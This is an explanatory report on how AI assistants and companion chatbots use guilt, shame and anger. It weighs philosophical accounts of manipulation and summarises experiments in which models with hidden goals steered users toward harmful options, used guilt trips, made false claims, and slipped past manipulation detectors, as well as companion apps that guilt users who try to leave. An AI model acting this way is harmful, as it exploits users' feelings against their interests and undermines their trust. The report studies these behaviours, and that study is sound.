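Soothing someone may weaken the urge to make amends even if nobody tells them they were right. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal, *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation*. Cheng and colleagues did not measure guilt, so their experiments can't show that reduced guilt made people less willing to apologise. People may have felt just as guilty but seen less need to act, or they may have changed their minds about who was at fault.

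Guilt isn't always deserved. A tenant whose rent was late because the bank lost the transfer has done nothing wrong, and an assistant that says so is kind and accurate. People also feel guilty about leaving someone who mistreats them, and encouraging them to apologise could put them in danger. The assistant therefore has to judge whether the guilt is deserved as well as how strong it is. Since it usually hears only one side, it will sometimes have to say that it can't tell.

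Anger can also help the tenant by leading them to demand the money back, and an assistant that treats anger only as something to calm might talk them out of a fair claim. Agreeing with everything an angry person says is also risky. A tenant who is told that the friend is a thief may send a message that ends the friendship and any chance of repayment.

### Being kind and truthful

Harsh criticism can do harm too. A tenant who is left feeling like a failure may close the chat and put off writing for another week, since shame often makes people hide. People may also be less willing to listen. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the ELEPHANT paper, cites Motley (2013) for the claim that people are more likely to take polite advice than harsh or commanding advice.

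The experiments on sycophantic advice partly support this worry. Participants were less willing to return to the disapproving source, so a real user might switch to an assistant that flatters them. But the same participants were more willing to repair the conflict, which suggests disapproval doesn't generally make people withdraw. For the live chats, the researchers chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. Someone who is already deeply ashamed could react quite differently.

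Models can produce replies that avoid both problems. In one example from *ELEPHANT*, a user says they have a "psycho girlfriend". GPT-5 acknowledged that this sounded stressful, suggested looking at specific behaviour instead of labels, and asked what had been happening. In another, a parent told their daughter that she was "young and stupid". Gemini accepted that the daughter may have been disrespectful, but said the parent was wrong and explained how hurtful the remark was. It criticised what the parent said without calling them a bad parent, which makes the parent more likely to feel guilt than shame.

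Getting models to do this consistently is harder. The same paper reports mixed results from rewriting users' questions in the third person, training models against sycophantic replies, and using models tuned for truthfulness. It does not settle when such measures are worth a less pleasant experience for the user.

For the tenant, a kind and truthful reply might begin: "It's infuriating when a friend lets you down like this. Your landlord hasn't heard from you in three weeks, though, so I'd start with a short apology and the date you can pay." This acknowledges the anger without treating it as an excuse. It doesn't try to talk the tenant out of feeling guilty, because they did wait too long, but it suggests something they can do now. The assistant could add that landlords often have a mortgage to pay, which would help the tenant see the other side, but repeating the point could pressure the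 tenant into promising money they need for food.

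## When does using a predicted feeling become manipulation?

Mentioning the landlord's mortgage once may be considerate, while constant reminders look more like manipulation. Both rely on the same prediction that the tenant will feel guilty, so the prediction can't explain the difference.

Everyday usage gives only a rough guide. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) lists tactics commonly called manipulative. One is making someone feel guilty about what they want to do. Another is making someone feel bad about themselves and then presenting a choice as the remedy. But according to the entry, inducing guilt may not be manipulative if what the person wants to do is seriously immoral. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what manipulative tactics have in common, and these accounts differ on when inducing guilt, shame or anger is manipulative.

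### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. Persuasion, in the paper's narrow sense of giving reasons or incentives, happens in the open, and so does coercion, which leaves a person only one acceptable option. Manipulation interferes with how the person decides, so the decision is no longer fully their own.

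In one of their examples, a person arguing with a partner knows the partner still feels guilty about something unrelated from the week before, and subtly mentions it to weaken the partner's resolve. An assistant that remembers past chats could do the same with anything a user has confessed.

The main objection is that some manipulation is obvious. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her how frightened her parents will be. Janice feels very guilty and cancels. She may know what Mike is doing, but his behavior still seems manipulative.

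Susser and colleagues reply that an open guilt trip isn't manipulation. In their view, Mike has coerced Janice if she can't resist the guilt, but if she can resist it and gives in anyway, she has made her own decision for a bad reason. This is consistent, but calling a weekend of reproaches "coercion" stretches the word.

Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices. If a lender sends two tenants the same shaming message and only one sees through it, the account implies that the lender manipulated only the other. Klenk worries that this shifts responsibility to victims and makes educating the public look like a complete remedy.

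### Faulty mental states

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, so an open guilt trip can count if the guilt is unwarranted or excessive.

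Philosophers disagree about how to judge whether a feeling is appropriate. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's own view. On this version, Mike isn't manipulating Janice, because he sincerely thinks she should feel extremely guilty. Other philosophers use an objective standard, under which he is manipulating her if her guilt is out of proportion. The objective standard is easier to apply to AI, because it is unclear what a model regards as appropriate.

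Pressure is a harder case for this account. Suppose a debt collector's chatbot sends the tenant a true, polite reminder every hour, and the tenant pays to make it stop. The tenant may have no false beliefs or misplaced guilt, yet the tactic resembles nagging, which people often call manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle proposed in 2025 that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment, which is also a kind of mistake. That would cover a tenant who pays despite knowing the money should go on food, but not one who sensibly decides that some peace is worth the money.

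### Careless influence

Klenk defines manipulation as influence that is careless about the other person's reasons. An influencer manipulates someone by choosing a method to get them to do, think or feel something while disregarding whether the method reveals any reasons they have for it. The manipulator would have chosen the method even if it revealed no such reasons.

Klenk applies this to notifications from a meditation app. The notifications aren't manipulative if the designers send them to show users that they have reason to meditate, but they are if the designers send them to increase engagement no matter what, even if meditating would do the users good.

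Critics can object that this account is too broad because it covers parents who distract a small child instead of explaining, as well as many sellers. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. But then we can't decide whether to object to something just by establishing that it is manipulative.

The account does help with systems that have no clear intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases engagement. It could make users angry without anyone planning it. The algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone if manipulation requires intent, but it may if carelessness is enough. In that case, designers who took too little care to prevent this may be responsible.

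### When a feeling fits the facts

To judge whether guilt is faulty, we need to know when it is appropriate. In an influential 2000 paper, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguished two things "appropriate" can mean: that an emotion is fitting, in that it represents its object accurately, or that it is morally good to feel. *The good fit* (Yao, 2023) recounts their example of a widowed parent whose grief would harm the children. The parent may have a moral reason not to grieve, but grief is still fitting because the death is sad. D'Arms and Jacobson call it the "moralistic fallacy" to infer that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it.

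Guilt fits when a person has done wrong, and anger fits when someone has wronged them. The tenant let three weeks pass without writing to the landlord, so some guilt fits. The friend broke a promise to repay the loan, so anger fits too. An assistant that tells the tenant there is nothing to feel guilty about, merely because guilt is unpleasant, makes a mistake similar to the moralistic fallacy.

A true reminder of a broken promise can be legitimate even if the speaker intends it to cause guilt. "You told your landlord you'd pay on the first" states a fact that matters to what the tenant should do next, and feeling guilty is one way of taking that fact seriously. Portmore goes further in *Deserving to Suffer*, arguing that people who have culpably wronged someone owe it to that person to feel guilt.

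Shame is harder to justify in this way because it concerns the whole person, and one late payment is weak evidence of a serious personal flaw. A message that makes the tenant feel like a failure therefore implies more than the facts support, even if every sentence in it is true.

Yao rejects D'Arms and Jacobson's view that an emotion's fit is morally neutral, and argues that feeling accurately also requires caring about the right things. Whoever is right, an assistant can't decide whether guilt fits without judging what the tenant owes. If the landlord had left the heating broken all winter, people would disagree about how much guilt the tenant should feel over late rent.

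Guilt can be the right kind of feeling, and so fit in this basic sense, but still be excessive. In *True Blame*, Clarke and Rawling discuss the requirement that fitting blame be neither an overreaction nor an underreaction to the offence. By that standard, a tenant who lies awake hating themselves over three weeks' rent feels more guilt than the facts warrant.

Timing matters too. A reminder at noon gives the tenant a chance to call the landlord, while the same reminder at 3 a.m. can only keep them awake. The tenant may also be too panicked or exhausted to think it over. The Stanford entry suggests that financial and emotional desperation can make people especially vulnerable to pressure.

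Fit also doesn't depend on who benefits. A lender could remind the tenant of the same broken promise, accurately and without exaggeration, to sell an expensive loan. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) first ask whether an influence is manipulation, and then whether it is wrong. The second answer depends on whose interests it serves, how vulnerable the user is, how much power each side has, and whether the user can undo the result. The tenant risks little by apologizing to the landlord but may find a signed loan agreement hard to escape.

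### Four replies to the tenant

Suppose an assistant predicts that the tenant feels guilty, ashamed and angry. The table applies the three accounts to four possible replies. In the loan example, the assistant's operator earns a commission that the tenant doesn't know about.

| Reply | Hidden influence that exploits a vulnerability? | Faulty mental state? | Careless of the tenant's reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
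| **Softer wording:** "What could you pay this week?" | Hidden, but exploits nothing | No | Possibly |
| **The landlord's position:** "Your landlord said the mortgage is due on Friday." | No, if the purpose is plain | No, if the guilt is in proportion | No, if the assistant mentions it because it is a reason to act |
| **Shame to sell a loan:** "Most people your age can pay their rent. With this loan, nobody needs to know you couldn't." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
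| **Anger to prolong the chat:** "He's probably laughing at you. What else has he done?" | Yes, if the tenant can't tell why it is asking | Yes, if the anger exceeds what the friend did | Yes |

The loan pitch is manipulation on every account, but the reasons differ, which matters when the details change. If the assistant disclosed the commission and the tenant could see that it was using shame to sell the loan, the influence would no longer be hidden. But the shame would still be excessive, and the assistant would still be using it whether or not the tenant had good reason to borrow.

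Stoking anger is less clear-cut because the tenant has a right to be angry. On Noggle's account, the fault has to be that the anger is too strong or that it distracts the tenant from the landlord, whom the tenant still hasn't contacted. This objection would be weaker if the friend's conduct justified fury, even though the tenant would still lose an hour to the chat. Klenk's account handles this better, because the assistant would have asked what else the friend had done whether or not the answer gave the tenant a reason to be angrier.

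Mentioning the landlord's mortgage is the most defensible way to use guilt here, if the mortgage is real. But a debt collector's chatbot might send the same sentence only because it gets tenants to pay quickly. On Klenk's account, that would be manipulative even when the sentence is true. The tenant can't tell the difference from one message, but a tester could by changing the facts so that the landlord has no mortgage. A system that selects messages because they give tenants good reasons to pay would then stop mentioning one.

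The accounts also disagree about softer wording, the least harmful reply. An assistant that softens its wording to make the tenant feel less ashamed, without caring whether the wording gives them any reason to, seems to meet both of Klenk's conditions. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose work the Stanford entry discusses, also counts calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means as manipulation, but regards much of it as a harmless way to make social life easier. A developer who banned everything either Klenk or Cohen calls manipulation might therefore ban ordinary tact.

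### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm comes from undermining a person's ability to reason and decide, and under the paper's definition manipulation always causes it. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation changes what the person believes or does in a way that is against their interests.

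Process harm can therefore occur without outcome harm. A tenant suffers only process harm if they ignore the loan pitch, or if the assistant shames them into a loan that happens to prevent an eviction. A bad result doesn't prove manipulation, either. A tenant who hears an honest remark about the landlord's mortgage and pays with their food money is worse off, but nobody manipulated them, so this is neither kind of harm.

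People disagree about whether the tenant who avoided eviction has grounds for complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who manipulates a friend to keep them from returning to an abusive partner. The manipulation may be right on balance, but helping without it would seem better, which suggests that manipulation counts against an act even when something else outweighs it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser et al., 2019) calls the damage to autonomy "deeper" and "more insidious" than any economic loss.

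Others are less sure that manipulation is wrong in itself. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. Klenk, whose work Akbulut and colleagues draw on, doesn't assume that manipulation is harmful in itself.

Akbulut and colleagues estimate process harm by propensity, the frequency of manipulative cues in a model's messages. They estimate outcome harm by efficacy, the change in people's beliefs and behaviour. Neither measures harm directly. Efficacy also includes changes that honest arguments produce, and a changed belief may be an improvement.

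### Should the assistant say that it is adapting?

An assistant that softens a question because it expects the user to feel ashamed usually doesn't tell them it has done so. One objection is that the user then can't correct a mistaken guess. A user who isn't ashamed may never learn that the assistant left something out to spare their feelings.

Developers can't justify choosing wording for its emotional effect just by arguing that any wording affects how people feel. The Stanford entry offers a counterexample to this kind of argument. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a job rival out the door on purpose.

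However, people often adapt to one another's feelings without saying so, and saying so can defeat the purpose. An assistant that says "I think you're ashamed, so I didn't ask why you lent the money" could cause the shame it was trying to prevent.

Susser and colleagues suggest that people don't need to know about every influence on them, as long as they can rely on reasonable assumptions. A smoker who sees a graphic warning on a cigarette packet can guess why it is there and roughly how it works. Similarly, the tenant probably assumes that an assistant will try to be tactful, but not that it tries to keep them angry or earns commission on loans. On this view, the assistant can be tactful without saying so, but hiding the commission takes advantage of the tenant's trust.

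That seems right for a single reply. It is less convincing when the assistant builds a record of what makes a user feel guilty or ashamed, since few users would expect this. A provider could tell users once that the assistant adapts to their likely feelings, and let them see and correct its guesses. Such a notice wouldn't excuse the loan pitch, which would still make the tenant feel more shame than a late payment deserves.

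## Do appeals to guilt and outrage change what people believe and do?

A loan pitch that shames the tenant is objectionable even if the tenant ignores it, but it does more harm if it works. Charities, advertisers and political campaigns used guilt and anger long before chatbots existed, and research on their messages gives a rough idea of how much such appeals change what people believe and do.

### Guilt, shame and anger in ordinary messages

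A guilt appeal shows people that their behaviour falls short of their own standards, and often suggests a way to make up for it. *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combined 26 studies with 7,512 participants and found an average effect of g = 0.19, meaning that people who received an appeal scored on average 0.19 standard deviations higher than a comparison group. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who received the appeal would score higher about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if appeals had no effect. The average covers seven kinds of outcome, including how guilty people felt, so it doesn't measure changed behaviour alone.

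The effect depended partly on who was responsible for the harm, how close the person was to the victim, and whether the message recommended a way to make amends. Such a recommendation gives people a way to relieve their guilt, but it can also put them off if it is too forceful. Peng and colleagues cite experiments in which guilty people responded well to subtle hints about making amends but could feel coerced by outright demands, such as a request for a donation.

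Psychologists call resistance to this kind of pressure reactance. *Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion* (Walter, Tukachinsky and colleagues, 2018) describes how it can make a guilt appeal fail, because too much guilt makes people angry and they reject the message. The tenant might write the letter after one mention of the landlord's mortgage but close the chat after the fifth. An average effect of 0.19 could therefore mean that most people were persuaded a little, or that some were persuaded a lot and others became more resistant.

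Shame may work differently from guilt. Peng and colleagues cite studies in which guilt was associated with apologising but shame was not. A message that makes the tenant feel like a failure gives them nothing to put right, so it seems unlikely to get them to write a letter, though it might be more effective at selling them a loan that promises to hide the problem.

The evidence that anger persuades people is weaker than many assume. Walter and colleagues combined 55 studies with 6,805 participants and found a small effect on behaviour (r = 0.15, or about 2% of the variation) that only just reached statistical significance. They found no significant effect on attitudes or intentions. Anger had a larger effect when it concerned the subject of the message, when the arguments were strong, and when the message told people what they could do. The strength of the arguments mattered mainly at lower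 levels of anger. If that holds in conversation, a chatbot that first makes the tenant furious with the friend could then get the tenant to accept worse advice.

Anger also affects the person it is aimed at. *The advantages and disadvantages of interpersonal anger* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) covers 67 papers and 15,462 people. It reports that targets of anger concede more and do more to solve the problem, but they also behave less helpfully in general and think worse of the angry person.

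### An experiment with 10,101 people

Most of that research used fixed messages. A chatbot can answer objections and change tactics during a conversation, so Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether one can change people's minds. They recruited 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100.

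The researchers then assigned participants to one of three conditions. In the explicit-steering condition, Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use manipulative cues to reach it. In the covert-goal condition, it had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. The remaining participants used no AI and read a set of cards that favoured one side.

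The eight cues were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, casting doubt on the user's own perception, casting doubt on the people and institutions around them, and "othering and maligning" (disparaging or unfairly blaming an out-group). Neither shame nor outrage had a separate cue. Othering and maligning is the closest to outrage, since it gives people someone to condemn.

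After the conversation or the cards, participants gave their opinion again and chose whether to act on it. They could sign a petition, for example, or give up part of their bonus payment for a supplement trial. The table shows how many of the people who started on the other side switched to the side that the model or the cards favoured, calculated from the study's counts:

| Subject | Cards, no AI | Covert goal | Explicit steering |
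|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Talking to the model changed more minds than reading the cards on policy and finance. On health, only the explicitly steered model beat the cards, which were unusually persuasive on that topic. Effects on behaviour were smaller. About 40% of people in the two AI conditions were willing to sign a petition for the favoured side, compared with 34% of those who read cards. In finance, about 61% staked their extra bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 52%. Donations to a campaign group and purchases of supplements did not differ significantly between conditions.

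The researchers also had a language model look for the eight cues in the policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% without it. These rates are approximate, because the same model classified 95% of clear examples correctly but matched human labels on only 57% of a set chosen to be difficult.

Compared with a covert goal alone, explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies about policy but had no significant effect on what people went on to believe or do. This is the study's best evidence on whether the cues worked, because people were randomly assigned to versions of the model. Individual cues could still have had an effect if one won people over while another put them off, leaving the total about the same.

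The correlations differed by cue. Conversations that contained appeals to guilt or fear tended to end with less change in belief and behaviour. Conversations in which the model disparaged an out-group, or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the user, tended to end with more change in belief.

The data can't establish that guilt backfires or that outrage works, because the model controlled when each cue appeared. It may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. Policies that lent themselves to blaming an out-group may also have been easier to argue for. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests, either. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, though the researchers tested fewer because they left out the rarest cues. With 32 tests, one or two would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers also revised these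 results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

In the policy conversations, people rated the two versions of the model almost equally helpful, at 4.24 and 4.25 out of 5, though they found the explicitly steered version a little less balanced, at 3.50 compared with 3.70. Strong reactance to guilt and fear would probably have made them like the steered version less. Most people apparently didn't mind the extra cues much, or didn't notice them.

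The study had no condition in which the model argued openly and honestly for one side, so it can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of a good argument in a conversation. Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and policy, they were more willing to act, even though fewer of them became surer of their view. A guilt appeal that fails in one country could therefore succeed in another.

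### Spotting manipulation and forecasting its effect

A company might scan replies for manipulative language to protect users. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen and colleagues tested whether such scans predict how far people's beliefs move. Their project, PUPPET, had 1,035 participants in the US and UK, who each discussed an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", with GPT-4o.

Some participants talked to a GPT-4o assistant that had a hidden incentive, either harmful (such as pushing risky investments) or in the user's interest. At each turn, the researchers offered it three random tactics, and it could use one or none. The full list included guilt, moral outrage and "shame spirals", in which the model treats a small fault as a sign of a deeper inadequacy. Other participants talked to a neutral assistant. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated their agreement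 with a related statement from 0 to 100.

Ratings moved up or down by about 16 points on average, and harmful incentives roughly doubled the odds of a move towards the harmful belief. Shen and colleagues applied nine detectors from earlier research, but these had little or no correlation with the size of the moves. Eight had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

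The detectors may still be good at finding manipulative language, which is what their designers built them for. The comparison also put them at a disadvantage, because it counted a tenant who moved 15 points away from what a guilt trip urged the same as one who moved 15 points toward it. Even trained people found the tactics hard to label, agreeing on only 55% of the replies they both checked. Still, a company can't assume that a conversation with no flagged language left the user's beliefs unchanged.

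Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to forecast the change directly. Four models read the conversation, the statement and the person's first rating, then predicted the second rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones as follows:

| Model | Conversation only | Conversation and user profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.43 |
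| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

GPT-4o's correlation of 0.46 means that its predictions account for about 21% of the variation (0.46² ≈ 0.21). They were typically off by 20 points, a modest improvement on the roughly 22 points from always guessing the average change.

The profiles contained each person's age, income, personality scores, moral values and goals, and only DeepSeek performed noticeably better with them. This fits the earlier finding that facts about a person only slightly improve predictions of what they feel.

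The models also read the whole conversation, including the user's replies, and a tenant who has written "OK, you've convinced me" is easy to predict. A manipulative system wouldn't have this advantage, because it has to predict how the user will react to a message before sending it.

### A hidden goal may be enough

A smaller experiment also suggests that the choice of tactics matters less than one might expect. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary problems with four solutions each, one good and three harmful. Some chose purchases, such as a fitness tracker. Others chose how to respond to emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend, where one harmful option was to blame themselves.

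Each participant then discussed the options with a version of GPT-4o. One version tried to help. Another had a hidden goal of steering the person towards a particular harmful option. The last had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics. The table shows how often people changed their preference:

| Change after the conversation | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
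|---|---|---|---|
| To a harmful option (purchases) | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| To a harmful option (emotional problems) | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| To the best option (purchases) | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| To the best option (emotional problems) | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful purchases, including 35.8% for the neutral assistant, but the gap is large in both sets of figures. The list of tactics did not raise these rates, though the study had too few participants to rule out a modest difference.

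The assistant with the list used guilt trips in 5.1% of its replies about emotional problems and 2.4% of those about purchases. It made people feel good far more often, in 45.8% and 29.8% of replies respectively, so a search for only guilt and shame would have missed most of what it did.

The tactics may have made the assistant's hidden goal easier to notice. In the purchase scenarios, 13.2% of participants whose assistant had only a hidden goal mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 28.9% of those whose assistant also had the list of tactics. About four in five still called it helpful. For emotional problems, fewer than 10% mentioned such signs with either manipulative assistant. A tenant asking how to handle the friend may therefore be less suspicious than one asking about a loan, even though people's choices shifted less on emotional problems.

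The choices were imaginary, and nobody lost any money. Even so, the result suggests that banning particular tactics may not be enough to prevent harm. For example, an assistant that earns commission on loans might steer the tenant towards one without mentioning shame.

### Facts or personal details?

In the largest test so far, personal information did little to make AI more persuasive, although much of the worry about persuasive AI is that it will work out what moves each person and use it on them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

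Giving models personal information, such as a person's age, ideology, party or explanation of their view, increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points, and by less than 1 point with every method tested. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence had a much larger effect, moving people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, did significantly worse than telling the model only to be persuasive.

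Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have been why it persuaded people, since telling another model to make things up didn't significantly increase persuasion. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

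Other studies have found larger gains from tailoring. Matz and colleagues (2024), cited by Akbulut and colleagues, found that AI-written messages were significantly more persuasive when they matched a person's psychological profile than when they were untailored. Salvi and colleagues (2025), cited by Shen and colleagues, found that GPT-4 was markedly more persuasive than human opponents in debates when it had a few demographic facts about the person it was debating.

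The format may explain part of the disagreement. Matz and colleagues tested short advertisements, which readers can't reply to. In a long conversation, people explain what they think and what worries them, so even a model without a profile can soon tailor its replies to them, and a profile adds less. Akbulut and colleagues also point out that studies define personalisation differently.

Findings about political opinions may also be a poor guide to the tenant's case. Facts matter a great deal in an argument about high-speed rail, but someone deciding at midnight whether to take a loan may be more open to an appeal to shame. These experiments did not test people in real distress, and Sabour and colleagues screened out anyone with a reported mental or physical health condition. The studies also did not test guilt as a way to keep someone from leaving a chat, where the person only has to stay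 a little longer.

### Does predicting feelings make a system better at manipulating?

A model that predicts feelings well is not necessarily good at moving people through their feelings, even though feelings do move people. The system has to predict the feeling correctly and find words that produce it. The feeling then has to change behaviour in the intended direction, and some of the effect is lost at each step.

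A rough calculation shows how much can get lost. Suppose a model's predictions of anger correlate with people's actual anger at 0.5, and that anger correlates with behaviour at 0.15, the figure that Walter and colleagues found for anger appeals. If the predictions are related to behaviour only through anger, the two correlations multiply:

0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075

That accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in behaviour. Raising the accuracy of the predictions to 0.9 would increase this to only about 1.8%, because the feeling itself has a weak effect on what people do.

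But the calculation wrongly assumes that anger or guilt affects everyone in the same way. Suppose a debt collector sends a guilt-inducing reminder to 100 tenants. Thirty pay $50 more than they otherwise would, 20 resent the pressure and pay $50 less, and the other 50 ignore it. The collector gains $500. If a model could identify the 30 perfectly, the collector would write only to them and gain $1,500. With a less accurate model that picked 21 of the 30 and mistakenly included 6 of the 20, the collector would still gain $750.

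These invented numbers illustrate that prediction would be most useful to a manipulator when the same message persuades some people and repels others. Research on reactance suggests that guilt appeals can have this mixed effect. However, predicting guilt alone might not be enough, since the tenants who pay less may feel just as guilty as those who pay more. The model would have to predict how each tenant responds to pressure.

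None of these experiments tested the link directly. A direct test would compare two systems with the same goal and tactics, only one of which could use predictions of what the user feels. Sabour and colleagues came close, but both of their manipulative assistants reasoned about the user's emotions, so the study can't show what that reasoning contributed. In PUPPET, models forecast changes in belief only after the conversations had ended, so the forecasts couldn't influence anyone. The personal information in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues covered people's opinions and backgrounds but not what they were feeling.

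In one part of that study, Hackenburg and colleagues did use predictions to choose what a model said. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's belief. At every turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This increased the persuasiveness of open Llama models by 2.32 points and made a small Llama model at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models, the average gain was only 0.63 points.

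So prediction can make a chatbot more persuasive. But this system predicted changes in belief, and nothing in the results suggests it worked by exploiting feelings. The replies it chose for the Llama models contained more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. A lender that knows which tenants took out a loan could train a model on that record in the same way, without having it predict what tenants feel.

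## How do apps and companion chatbots use guilt and shame?

Companies were shaming customers long before software could predict people's feelings. Suppose a lender's website offers the tenant a loan to cover the late rent, with two buttons labeled "Get my money" and "No thanks, I don't mind being evicted". Designers call this confirmshaming, which means wording the option to decline so that choosing it feels foolish or embarrassing. The lender doesn't need to know anything about the tenant, because every visitor sees the same two buttons.

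### Shame on a button

Confirmshaming is one kind of dark pattern, a design that steers users towards what benefits the provider and against their own interests or wishes. For *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) used a program to visit about 11,000 English-language shopping sites, put products in the basket and continue towards the checkout. They searched the text it collected and found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those visited. Confirmshaming accounted for 169 of the patterns, on 164 sites (about 1.5%). Most cases were in pop-ups that offered a discount in return for an email address, where the refusal might read "No thanks, I like paying full price".

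These figures are several years old and were probably too low even then, because the program checked only the text of product, basket and checkout pages. They also don't measure whether dark patterns work, which the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested in experiments published in 2021. They found that dark patterns made American adults much more likely to sign up for a dubious data-protection service. Since the designs combined several tactics, the result doesn't measure the effect of shaming alone.

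The purpose of a confirmshaming button is obvious, so Mathur and colleagues don't class it as covert. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires hidden influence, which means the button isn't manipulation on their account. It can still be manipulation on Noggle's account, because it encourages people to feel ashamed of refusing a discount when they have no reason to.

A button also has little power to shame users, since few people care whether a shop's website seems to disapprove of them. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues describe confirmshaming as an early, weaker form of designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships. A companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend or romantic partner, can go beyond a pop-up's hints of disappointment by claiming to be hurt and replying when the user tries to explain.

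### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The most detailed evidence comes from Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They studied goodbyes because a goodbye clearly signals that the user wants to leave. In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving, and goodbyes were more common after long conversations.

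The researchers then tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. In 200 new conversations per app, they exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent an ordinary goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The paper's abstract calls these "1,200 real farewells". The apps and their replies were real, but the researchers chose the goodbyes from a prepared list.

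Two people read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six categories:

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Makes the user feel they are leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving harms the chatbot | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that demand an answer | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% |
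| Restraint | Writes as if the user can't leave without permission | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user hadn't said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. Emotional neglect is the clearest appeal to guilt, since the chatbot tells users that they are hurting someone.

Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, an app designed for mental health and wellness, produced none. This shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, though Flourish may differ from the others in many ways besides its purpose.

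Reports of the study give two overall figures for the share of goodbyes that drew manipulative replies. An early version put it at 43%, but by September 2025 Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) was reporting just over 37%. The later figure matches the counts for the five apps other than Flourish, which produced 374 manipulative replies to 1,000 goodbyes (37.4%). Including Flourish lowers the share to 31%. The earlier figure may have come from leaving out Chai as well, which gives 347 of 800 (43.4%), though the match could be a coincidence. The later version of the study still says "nearly half" in its closing discussion.

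Emotional neglect accounted for 21% of the manipulative replies, but only about 8% of all goodbyes to the five apps drew such a reply. The 21% figure can therefore make the apps' use of guilt seem more frequent than it was.

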